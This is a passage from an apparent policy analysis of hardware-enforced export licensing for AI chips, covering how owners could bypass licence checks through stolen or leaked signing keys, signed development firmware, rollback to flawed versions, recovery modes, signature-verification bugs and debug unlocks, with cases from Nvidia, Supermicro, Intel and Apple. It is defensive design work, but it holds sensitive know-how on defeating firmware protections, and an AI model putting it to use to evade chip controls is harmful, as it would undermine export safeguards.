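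The leak included two code-signing certificates. Such a certificate ties a public key to a company's name, and anyone with the matching private key can sign software as that company. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022), both had expired years before the leak, in 2014 and 2018. Malicious software signed with them still appeared one day after the leak.

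Windows accepted it because of an old exception. IT Pro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explains that Windows normally requires a timestamp proving that a signature was made before the certificate expired, but waives this for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The newer Nvidia certificate qualified by two days. Microsoft could have blocked both certificates, but ThreatDown noted that Microsoft might be reluctant to do so because it could also stop genuine Nvidia drivers from loading.

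The theft shows that a leading chip vendor can lose signing keys to extortionists, who presumably had far fewer resources than a state intelligence service. Two of the complications would also affect a licence scheme. An expiry date is useless if the device doesn't enforce it, and a chip that its owner keeps offline has no reliable way to determine the date. Withdrawing a key can also disable legitimate products. However, the stolen certificates were used to identify software to Windows, and the published accounts describe no theft of the keys that sign the firmware Nvidia's chips check at start-up. The breach is therefore not evidence that anyone outside Nvidia can sign H100 firmware.

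Other companies have lost keys of that kind. A presentation at the security conference RSAC (2025) describes a 2023 breach at the computer maker MSI that exposed keys for Intel Boot Guard, Intel's version of secure boot, and affected more than 100 MSI devices. It also describes a suspected leak of similar keys from the laptop maker Clevo in 2025. A vendor can also undermine its own key without any theft. *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation*, by the firmware security firm Binarly, reports that a Supermicro server controller trusted a test key, which developers have little reason to guard.

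Vendors can plan for the loss of a signing key. A Caliptra chip can recognise up to four vendor keys of its main type, and setting a fuse revokes one so that the vendor can move to the next. The specification also recommends spreading some of the signing keys across hardware security modules in different places, which sign files without releasing the key. But revocation works only on a chip whose fuse someone has set, and a smuggler won't set it. If a key is stolen, the vendor can therefore protect the chips it hasn't shipped and those whose owners cooperate.

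Requiring a second signature is more useful for chips that are out of reach. Caliptra can require one signature from the vendor and another from the company that owns the chip, so that owners can approve updates before their machines run them. Under a licence scheme, the regulator could hold the second key instead. A thief would then need both keys, and a dishonest employee at the vendor could not release firmware alone. The regulator could also refuse to sign a version that left out the licence check by mistake, but it would catch the mistake only if its staff examined the code.

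One drawback is that two organisations would have to act before any urgent fix went out. Another is that putting a government key in commercial chips would probably draw political objections. In the current Caliptra design, the chip also does not enforce the second key's identity if the fuses hold no fingerprint of that key, so the factory would have to set those fuses before export.

Petrie suggests that licences require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of those approved. The same rule could work for firmware. With three regulators, a thief would have to steal two keys, and losing one key would not halt updates. Petrie would keep vendors out of licensing decisions, because a company that fears bad publicity might not want to refuse a customer. He would still let vendors deliver the licences through servers they already run.

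### Which chips accept a file

A signature does not show which chips a firmware file is for. Suppose a vendor sells the same model with a licence check abroad and without one at home, and signs both versions of the firmware with the same key. If exported chips test only the signature, they will accept the domestic version, and an owner abroad can avoid the licence check with a single copy from any domestic data centre.

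A vendor could prevent this in several ways:

- **Give every chip the same firmware, with the licence check always on.** No unrestricted version exists to leak, but domestic customers need licences too.
- **Give every chip the same firmware, and mark exported chips with a fuse.** The firmware demands a licence wherever the fuse is set. A set fuse has to mean "licence required", because nobody can reset it. If it meant "exempt", an owner who found a way to set fuses could exempt their own chips.
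- **Use separate signing keys.** Exported chips hold the fingerprint of a different public key, so domestic firmware fails the signature check.
- **Tie each file to one chip's identity.** A leaked file then works on a single chip. For 100,000 chips, the vendor has to produce 100,000 signatures for every release, which means keeping the signing key in constant use, and that makes it harder to guard.

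The second and third options work when a chip's official destination is abroad. They would cover a chip sold lawfully to Malaysia and then moved to China, because the factory would have marked it for export. A chip sold to an American buyer and then smuggled out would still have domestic settings. Covering that chip too would require a check on every chip. Alternatively, the vendor could tie domestic firmware to individual chips and stop issuing new files for any that go missing, although the last file issued would keep working.

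The same precautions matter for firmware that engineers use internally, as Nvidia discovered in 2021. Gamers could not buy graphics cards that winter because people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum wanted them too. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware).

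The RTX 3060 went on sale with the mining limit on 25 February, and the limit lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia gave driver 470.05 to developers and to members of Microsoft's public test programme for Windows. Two hardware news sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card could mine at full speed with this driver. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations, and withdrew it. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to recall it. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day.

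The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked. One of these tested the width of the card's connection to the motherboard, since mining rigs often use a narrow one.

No one had to steal a key or break a signature to use Nvidia's leaked development build. The leak would have been harmless if the build had been tied to Nvidia's own test cards. If a vendor made the same mistake with licensed AI chips, one release could remove the restrictions on every chip that accepted it, even though all the cryptography worked as intended.

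In other respects, the limiter is a poorer guide to how well a licence check would hold up. It had to pick out one kind of program from everything a graphics card might run, and Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build because it treats all work alike. HotHardware's *NiceHash Unlocks 100% Of NVIDIA’s GeForce RTX 30 LHR Mining Limiter* reported that the mining company NiceHash had later restored full speed on many limited cards. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported 90% of full speed for the two models with the newest version of the limiter. If NiceHash did this by disguising what the card was computing, the trick would not work against a licence check.

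### Old versions and the rising minimum

Nvidia responded to the leaked driver with a form of rollback protection. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 would need driver 466.27 or newer. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had set a fuse or two so that the new chips rejected the old BIOS, and that the new BIOS rejected the old drivers.

The leaked driver, 470.05, was older than 466.27 despite its higher number, because Nvidia numbers its drivers by development branch. A chip that compared those numbers would have accepted the faulty 470.05 driver. Caliptra avoids this problem by using a separate security version number inside the signed file. The chip compares that number with a counter in its fuses.

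In this example, firmware with security version number 7 is the first to have a licence check. Version 8 has a bug that lets the owner stop the usage meter, and version 9 fixes it.

| Signed firmware | If the chip's minimum is 7 | If the chip's minimum is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, no licence check | Refused | Refused |
| Version 7, first licence check | Runs | Refused |
| Version 8, flawed licence check | Runs | Refused |
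| Version 9, fixed licence check | Runs | Runs |

With the minimum at 7, the chip blocks version 6, but the release of version 9 does not stop version 8 from running. An owner who has installed 9 can go back to 8 as long as the minimum stays at 7. An owner who never had version 8 can upgrade to it from version 7, so the attack may not involve a rollback. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip last updated before that release came out.

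For new chips, the vendor can set the minimum to 9 in the factory. For chips already in use, version 9 could raise the counter automatically the first time it starts, which is safer than relying on the owner to do it. An owner who wants to use the flaw will never start version 9, so the regulator has to use licences to press owners to update. It could withhold new licences until attestation shows that the minimum has risen, or put the new minimum in the licence, so that the chip must raise its counter before the licence takes effect.

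Either method fails once the owner has loaded version 8 and stopped the meter. The counter therefore has to rise before the owner learns of the flaw. Short licences help because each renewal gives the regulator another chance to raise the minimum. Petrie's design could support 18-day licences on 100 spare fuses, but a careful owner who heard of the flaw just after a renewal would still have more than two weeks to exploit it.

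Raising the minimum version after every release would be cautious, but it could use up the counter that enforces it. Caliptra requires each counter to support at least 64 steps and expects vendors to use them sparingly. At one step a month, a vendor would use 60 in five years, while one a week would exhaust a 64-step counter in 15 months. Frequent increases could also stop data-centre operators from returning to an earlier version when an update causes trouble, an ability the specification describes as critical for the largest cloud companies. A vendor would probably keep the steps for security fixes.

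Caliptra also lets a vendor turn off rollback protection with a fuse, for servers where another component manages firmware versions. Exported chips would have to ship with the protection on and no way for the owner to set that fuse later. A regulator could at least verify the setting, because Caliptra's attestation data include it, along with the minimum firmware version and the vendor key in use.

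Attestation can also reveal that a flawed version ran recently. Caliptra can switch firmware without a restart, so a chip could go from version 7 to version 8 and then to 9, while a report on its current state showed only version 9. Caliptra therefore keeps a record that firmware can add to but not erase. The record resets when the chip loses power, so an owner can clear it by switching the machine off.

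### Chips already sold

Rollback protection is weakest for chips that left the factory before licensing existed. The minimum firmware version they accept might be 3 when version 7 introduces the licence check. They would then still accept versions 3 to 6, which are validly signed but have no licence check, and the owner may have copies of all of them. Revoking the key that signed these versions doesn't help, because that, like raising the minimum, requires a change on the chip.

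The mining limiter started from a better position than a new limit on the H100 would. When a reader asked why miners couldn't use an older driver, Smith pointed out that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limit. An unrestricted driver existed only because Nvidia released it by accident. Every H100 version so far lacks such a limit.

Nvidia extended the limiter in May 2021, but only to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and "not to cards already purchased", as Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The new driver requirement for the RTX 3060 also covered only future shipments, so a card bought in March could keep using the leaked driver.

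A cooperative owner can still bring an old chip into the scheme by installing the licensing firmware and raising the chip's minimum firmware version past the last unrestricted one. Chips whose owners decline would probably sell for more on the black market. Inspectors might not be able to tell the two kinds apart by eye. Nvidia sold the revised RTX 3060 under the same label as the original, and a regulator would need attestation to distinguish licensed H100s from unlicensed ones.

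### Recovery, the host and the circuit board

Firmware updates sometimes fail partway, for example in a power cut, so most chips need a recovery mode that can replace firmware that no longer works. An owner can damage the firmware on purpose to trigger this mode. If the mode skips the signature check, the owner can use it to bypass secure boot. If it checks the signature but not the version, or restores a copy stored at the factory, it may bring back a flaw that the vendor already fixed.

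The remedy is to check recovery firmware the same way as any other firmware. Caliptra verifies the firmware it loads at each cold start, and if the signature fails, it reports that the chip needs recovery. A vendor could instead leave out recovery, but then a failed update might ruin a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Repair states, in which technicians may have wider access, have to be handled separately.

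Special-purpose firmware can cause similar trouble. Supermicro's January 2026 advisory on server controllers told customers that some machines needed "transition firmware" before they could take the latest fix, and that this firmware should be used only for upgrading. A customer protecting their own server will follow that instruction, but someone trying to bypass a chip's boot checks may not. The vendor would therefore have to build the restriction into the transition firmware or use the version counter to block that firmware after the upgrade.

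Loading firmware from the host, as the H100 does with its resource manager, avoids relying on a copy on the card that could be damaged, but rollback protection then has to cover the host's files too. Caliptra's rule that each separately signed stage has its own counter would achieve that. The chip must also copy a file into protected memory before checking it, because otherwise the owner could change the file in the host's memory between the check and its use. The H100's documented sequence follows this order for the first program it loads.

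A check is easier to bypass when a separate part on the circuit board performs it. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can do this by placing a device on the wiring between that part and the other components. The part may then approve one file while the main chip receives another. The H100's external CEC controller is such a part, though the FSP inside the package checks the same firmware again. Key revocation may be more exposed. If it depends on the CEC alone, as on the older A16 card, an owner who bypassed the CEC could keep using firmware signed with a revoked key.

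Even if every check were moved inside the chip package, a vendor still couldn't force an owner to install an update. The Caliptra specification acknowledges that an attacker with the hardware can "trivially nullify" update and recovery functions wherever they are located. An owner can't run unapproved code by blocking updates, but they can keep using an approved version with a known flaw.

### When the signature check is wrong

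Sound keys and version counters don't protect a device if the code that checks signatures has a bug. A well-documented example is the baseboard management controller in Supermicro servers, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor and update the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. The controller has its own firmware and checks the signature on each update.

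In January 2025, Supermicro released patches for three flaws that Nvidia's security researchers had found in that process. Two were programming errors in the code that reads an uploaded file, and could let an attacker run code on the controller. The third was a design error. The signature covered only certain parts of the file, and the controller read the list of those parts from the file it was checking. An attacker could alter the list so that a file containing unapproved code still passed the signature check.

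Binarly then found a way around the patch for the design error. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) also reports a similar flaw in another line of Supermicro products. This flaw defeated a feature sold as a root of trust. On the board Ivanov examined, that feature checked only the first stage of the controller's start-up, not the core of its operating system. The board would also accept older firmware.

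Supermicro issued new patches for both flaws, and Binarly bypassed those too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the January 2026 versions worked, more than a year after the first disclosure and after three rounds of fixes. Supermicro had kept the same signing keys. Ivanov found that other checks now blocked the older firmware, but he still advised changing the keys. On one product, the new checks ran in a less protected part of the controller than the old ones, where an attacker with full administrative rights might be able to bypass them.

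Supermicro lists dozens of affected motherboard models in its advisory on the two 2025 flaws and says it knows of no malicious use. Binarly's chief executive told SecurityWeek that the findings showed "how fragile firmware validation can be" (*Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*).

The failed patches are the most worrying part for a licence scheme. Each was a signed release that its makers believed to be safe, like version 8 in the example above, and a chip owner could have kept any of them. The attacks also required administrative access to the controller, which is a real obstacle for an outside hacker but not for the owner.

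The findings are not direct evidence about Nvidia's boot code, and control of a server's management controller does not by itself let anyone load unsigned firmware onto the GPUs. The design error is also avoidable. In Caliptra, the signature covers the table of contents, which holds a fingerprint of each piece of firmware, so changing the table makes the signature check fail.

### Flaws after a correct boot

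A chip's owner can take control of it even after it has started on approved firmware and passed every check. Firmware accepts commands and data from the host for as long as it runs, and a bug in how it handles them may let the owner take over the running code and stop the licence meter. Secure boot cannot detect this, because the file it checked has not changed. An attestation report based on measurements taken at start-up would also look normal. Restarting the chip removes the owner's code, but the owner can repeat the attack after each restart, which is little extra work on a machine that runs for weeks at a time.

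One defence is to keep the meter and the halt separate from code that deals with the host. Caliptra runs on its own small processor, isolated from the rest of the chip. Under its specification, its most valuable secrets should stay protected even if an attacker controls all the updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. A licence check designed to withstand the same attacker would need its most important parts in the boot ROM or in circuits, because no updatable firmware could be trusted to enforce it.

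A small program generally has fewer places for bugs, and more people can look for them if the code is public. The H100's resource manager controls most of what the chip does, and outsiders can't read the resource manager's source code. Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon, is designed to do as little as possible, and has published source code for both its circuits and its firmware. But because companies share the Caliptra design, a single flaw could affect chips from several of them, and none of them could patch it if it were in the boot ROM.

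Publishing the code helps attackers too, but keeping it private is not a dependable defence, so a licence check should still work even if the chip's owner has read all of its code. Sophos reported that the data Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen apparently included driver and firmware code. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, the group used the stolen source code to rebuild Nvidia's driver without the mining limits, and offered it for $10 before raising the price to $1 million. Nvidia did not confirm this in its statement on the breach.

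Formal verification gives stronger assurance than inspection. Engineers specify precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. This is much more practical for a few thousand lines of boot code than for a resource manager. A vendor could therefore formally verify the code that checks signatures, versions and licences, and leave the rest large and closed, provided the rest could not affect the meter.

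A proof shows only that software meets its written requirement, and that requirement can be too weak. Supermicro's original check might have satisfied a rule that the signature must match the parts on the list, but it needed a rule that the signature must cover all the code the controller will run. A proof about software also holds only if the processor executes each instruction correctly, which fault injection can prevent.

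## Debug modes: when test access bypasses the boot checks

Debug modes can defeat even a flawless signature check, because they let someone change its result afterwards. Debug access is designed to let an engineer pause a processor, read and rewrite its memory, and resume it from a different instruction. The owner of a licensed AI chip could use the same access to change the result of the licence check after it runs, without the vendor's signing key or a bug in the firmware.

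Vendors have good reasons to build in this access. A new chip may have defects anywhere among its billions of transistors. To find them, testers use scan chains, which link the chip's internal storage cells into long strings so that equipment can load test values and read back the results. Firmware developers need to pause their code and see what it is doing. When a customer returns a faulty chip, engineers want to know whether the fault is in the silicon, the memory or the firmware, because every other chip of that model may have it too.

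### Four things people call debug mode

| Kind of access | Who normally has it | What it could do to a licence scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware test port: connections through which outside equipment controls the chip's internals, usually following a standard called JTAG | Factory testers and the vendor's fault analysts | Let the owner alter the licence check or the meter while it runs |
| Engineering sample: an early chip whose security fuses are unset or hold development settings | The vendor's engineers and selected partners | Run unapproved firmware from the start, and help attackers study the production version |
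| Signed debug firmware: an approved file with checks removed or tools added | The vendor's firmware developers | Remove the licence check on every chip that accepts the file |
| Developer mode: a setting that helps customers tune their programs | Any customer | Usually nothing, unless the licence check depends on a protection that the mode turns off |

Closing one of these routes does not close the others. For example, Nvidia accidentally released a driver containing development code, which removed the mining limit on cards whose test ports nobody had touched.

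Using one of these routes can also open another. Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* covers a family of processors whose test port is closed by default. A company that builds products with these processors can also forbid opening the port while the system is running. Even then, according to the guide, a debug entry in the boot loader's signed certificate can open the port for one of the processor cores. So a boot loader that a developer signed for lab use, and that later leaked, could reopen a port that the company believed it had shut.

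### From blank silicon to scrap

Vendors control most of this access through the chip's lifecycle state. Nvidia does not publish the states its AI chips use, but Caliptra's are public. They belong to the Caliptra Subsystem, a larger package around the small security processor at the centre of the design. The table below draws on CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification and *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. A token in the table is a secret value that works like a password.

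| State | Purpose | Debug access | How the chip leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip from the factory | None | A token shared by every chip of the design |
| Test unlocked | Finding defects | Full, including scan chains | A token, except into repair |
| Test locked | Protecting chips in transit | None | A token |
| Manufacturing | Installing the chip's secrets and key fingerprints | Chip-level port open; more with a token | A token |
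| Production | Normal use | Closed until an authorised unlock | A token, to production end or repair |
| Production end | Normal use, with the repair state ruled out | Closed until an authorised unlock | To scrap only |
| Repair | Analysis of returned chips | Full, including scan chains | To scrap only |
| Scrap | Retirement | None; testers can still read the state | It cannot |

A chip can move to scrap from any working state without a token, but someone has to apply a signal to a physical pin. Moving a production chip into repair requires both the pin signal and a token. The chip stores its state in fuses, so it can never go back to an earlier one. An owner therefore can't return a production chip to the test state, even with the token that once let it out of the raw state.

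That token is still worth guarding. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a secret "global to all devices" and requires each company that uses the design to choose its own. Someone who stole both the token and a batch of blank chips could take the chips through manufacturing and install the fingerprint of their own public key. Those chips would pass every secure boot check while running the thief's firmware. A licence scheme therefore also has to account for chips that go missing before the vendor has finished setting them up, possibly from a packaging plant or test contractor outside the vendor's home country.

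The repair token needs more care because it works on finished chips. Under the provisioning guide, the factory writes the token into each chip's fuses, but the guide does not require a different token for each chip. If a vendor used one repair token for a whole product line, a single leak would let owners put any of those chips into a state with full debug access.

### An authorised unlock, step by step

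Engineers sometimes need to examine a production chip without retiring it. Caliptra has a procedure for this that does not change the lifecycle state.

1. Someone with access to the hardware sets a pin that signals a wish to debug, before the chip comes out of reset. Caliptra's circuits immediately erase the working copies of the device's secrets.
2. The person's equipment asks for a particular level of access. There are up to eight.
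3. The boot ROM answers with a challenge containing the chip's 32-byte identity and a new 48-byte random number.
4. Whoever holds the debug key for that level signs the challenge. The reply contains two public keys and two signatures, one made with a conventional algorithm and one with an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers.
5. The boot ROM compares a hash of the two public keys with the fingerprint in the chip's fuses for that level, then checks both signatures. If everything matches, it signals that the chip may open that level.

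Caliptra's updatable firmware can also run this exchange later, while the chip is in use, but only if someone has already set the pin. An intruder who controls the machine over the internet therefore can't start an unlock with software alone. An owner can easily set the pin, so the signature is the only part of the procedure that restrains them.

The signed reply works on only one chip because it is tied to the device identity, and the random number stops it from working after that chip restarts. Texas Instruments uses a certificate that also names one device but, judging by the checks listed in its guide, contains no random number. Anyone who kept a copy could reuse it on that device until the minimum accepted certificate version was raised.

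The company also offers a "wildcard" setting in which the processor skips the identity check, so one certificate opens every device that trusts the same key. The guide calls this convenient during development and warns against using it in production. For a licence scheme, a leaked wildcard certificate would be about the worst debug failure, because a smuggler could copy it to thousands of chips at no cost.

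The levels are meant to limit what an unlock reveals. In Caliptra, the lowest level opens the security processor itself and the controller that manages the chip's start-up. The company that builds the full chip decides what the other levels open, so a regulator would need that company's list, as well as Caliptra's published design, to judge what a given level would expose on an AI chip.

### Which secrets the chip erases

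The most important secret Caliptra erases is the unique device secret, a random value that each chip uses to derive its identity and its attestation keys. It also erases other keys held in the security processor and the field entropy, random values that an owner can add after purchase so that someone who stole the original secret at the factory can't impersonate the chip. Erasing them before the port opens keeps a debugger from copying them. Because this happens as soon as Caliptra detects the pin, the chip temporarily loses its secrets even if the request is refused.

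The documents are less clear about how long the secrets are gone. One passage in the hardware specification describes the data as "irreversibly destroyed", while two others call the erasure temporary. Most likely, the chip destroys only the copies in its working registers and keeps the originals in fuses. The main specification from CHIPS Alliance supports this reading, because it describes permanent destruction as a separate operation that sets every bit of the secret to one. It also requires a full power-off restart to close debug access again, after which the chip can presumably derive its old identity from the fuses.

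A remote verifier can tell when debug is unlocked. Caliptra includes the debug and lifecycle states in a certificate it creates at start-up, and sets a warning flag if debug is unlocked. But the certificate describes the chip's current state, and none of its documented fields counts earlier unlocks. After a restart, a chip that spent last month in debug mode may look the same as one that was never in debug mode.

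A bigger limitation of erasing secrets, for export licensing, is that the chip could lose every key it has and still multiply matrices at full speed. Caliptra's rules protect confidential data from someone with a debugger, and a cloud customer has nothing more to worry about once their keys are gone. But a smuggler who wants to train a model doesn't need the chip's identity or its attestation keys, and someone with a debugger can skip Petrie's licence check without knowing any secret.

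### Whether any AI chip uses this

There appears to be no public confirmation that any AI chip now on sale uses Caliptra's debug controls. In their commitments, Google, Microsoft and AMD don't name AI chips or specify which parts of the design each product will contain.

A company could truthfully advertise a chip with Caliptra inside that has none of the lifecycle controls described above, because the lifecycle and fuse controllers arrived with the 2.x generation. Microsoft describes Caliptra 1.0 as providing identity and measurement, and version 2.1 as a complete security subsystem. A CHIPS Alliance presentation (2025) lists debug unlock among the features of version 2.0. CHIPS Alliance announced the 2.1 circuit design in October 2025. Large chips usually take well over a year to go from finished circuit design to volume sales, so few products could contain version 2.1 yet.

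The H100 can't use the Caliptra design, because Nvidia was selling the chip before the first Caliptra specification came out in March 2024. Nvidia contributed to the specification, but that does not commit it to using the design in later chips.

### Nvidia's DevTools mode

Nvidia offers H100 customers a mode called DevTools, which sounds like a debug mode and is much more limited. In a developer post on the H100, Nvidia describes three settings for confidential computing:

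- **CC-Off** is normal operation, with none of the confidential-computing features active.
- **CC-On** activates all of them, including the firewalls around the chip, and disables the performance counters.
- **CC-DevTools** follows the same workflow as CC-On, but with "security protections disabled and performance counters enabled".

Performance counters record events inside the chip, such as how often a program waits for memory. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. CC-On disables them because an attacker could use the same numbers to infer what another customer is computing. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, DevTools opens the counters that profiling programs need.

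The administrator of the host machine can choose any of the three settings with an ordinary command, which takes effect after the GPU resets. Caliptra's authorised unlock, by contrast, requires a signature from someone other than the administrator.

Customers can find out whether a rented chip is in DevTools mode, because attestation fails on such a chip and the chip is clearly identified, according to Nvidia's release notes. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* also lists two relevant fields in the results its verifier returns, one for whether secure boot is on and one for debug status. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims*, the equivalent page for the switches that connect GPUs, defines debug status as whether debug facilities are enabled. It is unclear whether DevTools mode changes either field. The fields also don't prove that Nvidia ships GPUs with secure boot off, since their names seem to come from a general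 format for attestation results.

No public evidence shows that DevTools relaxes the firmware signature checks. The phrase "security protections disabled" is broad enough to cover them, but everything Nvidia says about the mode concerns customers' data and performance measurement. Nvidia has also authenticated its GPUs' firmware since the V100, several years before it offered confidential computing. If the check doesn't depend on confidential computing, there is little reason for a partly confidential mode to remove it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that the GPU will always run authenticated firmware, which, taken at face value, covers DevTools too. But the conclusion that DevTools keeps the checks is still an inference from Nvidia's own statements. To test it, someone would have to try loading altered firmware onto the chip in all three modes and see whether the firmware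 is blocked in each.

A smuggler would gain little from DevTools today, because CC-Off already lets them run any program they like. DevTools sets the GPU's ready state automatically instead of waiting for the customer to set it, which Nvidia lists among the issues in its release notes. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants to measure a program. But if Nvidia put a licence check at that step, any owner could use DevTools to bypass it without attacking the chip.

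Attestation might detect engineering samples of Nvidia's chips. According to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the signed GPU measurements include fuses as well as firmware. A chip with development fuses should then produce a mismatch if the measured fuses include the ones that control security, but Nvidia has not published a list of the fuses it measures.

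### Three cases from Intel and Apple

The following cases show how debug features have failed at companies with plenty of money and experience, though none of them involves an AI chip.

In November 2021, Intel disclosed a flaw, CVE-2021-0146, in some of its Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors. Mark Ermolov and Dmitry Sklyarov of the security firm Positive Technologies had found it with the independent researcher Maxim Goryachy. The processors failed to block unauthorised use of their test or debug logic, so a person with physical access could switch it on. Positive Technologies warned that an attacker could extract the encryption key from a stolen laptop and obtain a root key used in copy protection for films and other content.

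Of the three cases, this one is closest to the threat an export scheme faces. The attacker needed only the device, and the flaw affected whole product families. Intel responded with a firmware update distributed through computer makers, but an owner trying to escape a licence check would not install it.

In December 2023, Boris Larin and two colleagues at the security company Kaspersky described how spyware on iPhones had exploited the Apple flaw CVE-2023-38606. The spyware used undocumented hardware registers to write to memory that the phone's circuits were supposed to protect. The attackers had already used other bugs to take control of the operating system's core, and this hardware protection was the last barrier left. Kaspersky found no use of the registers in Apple's firmware. It guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory might have used them for debugging or testing, or that Apple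 had included them by mistake.

The phone's secure boot had worked correctly, and the attack began after the approved software was running. Apple fixed the flaw with a software update that denied access to the registers, but the registers remain in the phones. The case is some reason to worry about the H100's undocumented registers. If even one of them let the host write to memory that the licence meter uses, the effect could be similar.

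The third case, which required no design flaw, involves the "dev-fused" iPhones that Apple makes for its own engineers. Their fuses hold development settings, and many of the usual protections are off. In 2019, the technology news site Motherboard reported that collectors and security researchers were paying thousands of dollars for these phones on a grey market. Researchers valued them because they could examine software that is hidden on ordinary iPhones, including the security processor's code, and then look for bugs that also worked on ordinary iPhones.

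Stolen samples of an AI chip would be valuable mainly for research, since a few hundred of them would provide little computing power compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved. A team with one open sample could watch the licensing code run, find a bug in it, and use that bug on any number of production chips. A vendor can reduce the risk by giving samples different secrets and signing keys, so that those copied from a sample don't work on production chips. But attackers could still use a sample to learn how the code works, so the licence check has to be secure even against people who understand it, as it would if its source code were published.

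### When debug access is acceptable

Debug access and mandatory secure boot can coexist, but only under stricter conditions than vendors need to protect customers' data. Each unlock must apply to only one chip and require permission from someone who keeps a record of it. Unlocking the chip must erase any secret that would help forge or reuse a licence. A chip in debug mode must not do useful work without a licence. If one shared password, wildcard certificate or leaked debug image unlocks many chips, the licence scheme has failed, however carefully the vendor built everything else.

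Caliptra's challenge and reply tie each unlock to a single chip. To unlock the 10,000 chips that Petrie uses as his threshold, an owner would need 10,000 signed replies, and another 10,000 after every restart. This protects against a leaked reply, but a thief with the debug key could answer the challenge from every chip that accepts that key. The reference fuse layout in the provisioning guide has revocation bits for firmware signing keys but lists none for the debug keys. Unless the vendor added some, a stolen debug key would keep working for the life of the chips.

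One remedy is to give every chip its own debug key. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes a version of this for small wireless and embedded chips, and notes that a key may need less protection if it belongs to only one device. For 100,000 AI chips, the vendor would have to keep 100,000 private keys. It might instead compute them all from one master secret, but that would bring back the single point of failure.

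The vendor should at least keep debug keys separate from firmware keys. On the Texas Instruments processors, the same customer key signs both firmware and debug certificates, so someone who steals it can approve either one. Caliptra has separate key fingerprints for firmware and debug.

A vendor and a regulator could each hold one of the two private keys behind Caliptra's paired signatures. The chip requires both signatures, so neither party could unlock debug access on an exported chip alone. The published exchange does not require the same organisation to hold both keys. However, the signatures are paired in case one algorithm turns out to be weak. If someone broke the algorithm behind the vendor's key, only the regulator's key would still protect the chip.

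A vendor can easily record unlocks while the private key stays on a server that signs one request at a time. If the vendor had 100,000 licensed chips abroad and needed to examine 2% of them a year, it would sign about eight requests per working day, so a dishonest employee who unlocked 10,000 chips would stand out in the records. The chip should also count its unlocks in fuses, because a thief using a stolen key would not send requests to the vendor's server. The count would help only if a regulator later inspected the chip or received an attestation report from it.

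The condition about useful work is the hardest to meet, because it conflicts with the reason for opening the chip. An engineer chasing a fault that appears only under heavy load needs the chip to run at full speed. But Caliptra's exchange sets no time limit, and access stays open until someone cuts the power, so a chip with a steady supply could remain unlocked for months. A vendor could build in circuits that make an unlocked chip less useful. They could hold it to 1% of normal performance, the level the RAND working paper proposed for expired licences, so 10,000 unlocked chips would do the work of 100. They could cut the fast links to other GPUs, which large training runs depend on. Or they could allow full speed for a fixed number of clock cycles and then halt the chip, which would give an engineer enough time for most tests.

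These limits have to be in a part of the chip that the debugger can't reach. On Texas Instruments' processors, the core that runs the company's system firmware, which handles unlock requests, stays closed to the debugger even when the other cores are open. An AI chip could protect its licence meter and halt circuit in the same way. Scan chains are a bigger problem because they can reach almost any storage cell connected to them, including one that records whether the chip should halt. Caliptra reserves its fullest scan access for the test and repair states and gives an unlocked production chip a reduced version, but the chip's designer still has to exclude the licence circuits from that reduced access.

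Fuses need the same protection. For production chips, CHIPS Alliance requires that nobody can read or write Caliptra's own fuses while the test port is open. The same rule should cover the record of used licences. Otherwise an owner could use a brief, properly authorised debug session to tamper with settings that persist after the session ends.

If an owner sets Caliptra's debug pin and then fails the signature check, the chip loses access to its device secrets and the debug port stays closed, but the chip may continue to boot without its usual identity. Licensing code would have to refuse to run when it couldn't find that identity. If it treated the missing identity as a harmless error, the owner could use the chip without a license just by setting the pin with a jumper wire.

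### Disabling debug for good

A vendor could avoid most of these difficulties by permanently disabling debug access on chips for export. No debug key would then exist, so an owner could not get access through theft or bribery, though they might still try to glitch the lock. A regulator could confirm the setting by inspecting the fuses before export.

The name of a lifecycle state is not enough to establish that debug access has been removed. In Caliptra's production-end state, a chip can no longer enter the repair state, but the hardware specification still allows an authorised debug unlock. To remove that access, a vendor would also have to make sure that the fuses held no usable debug key.

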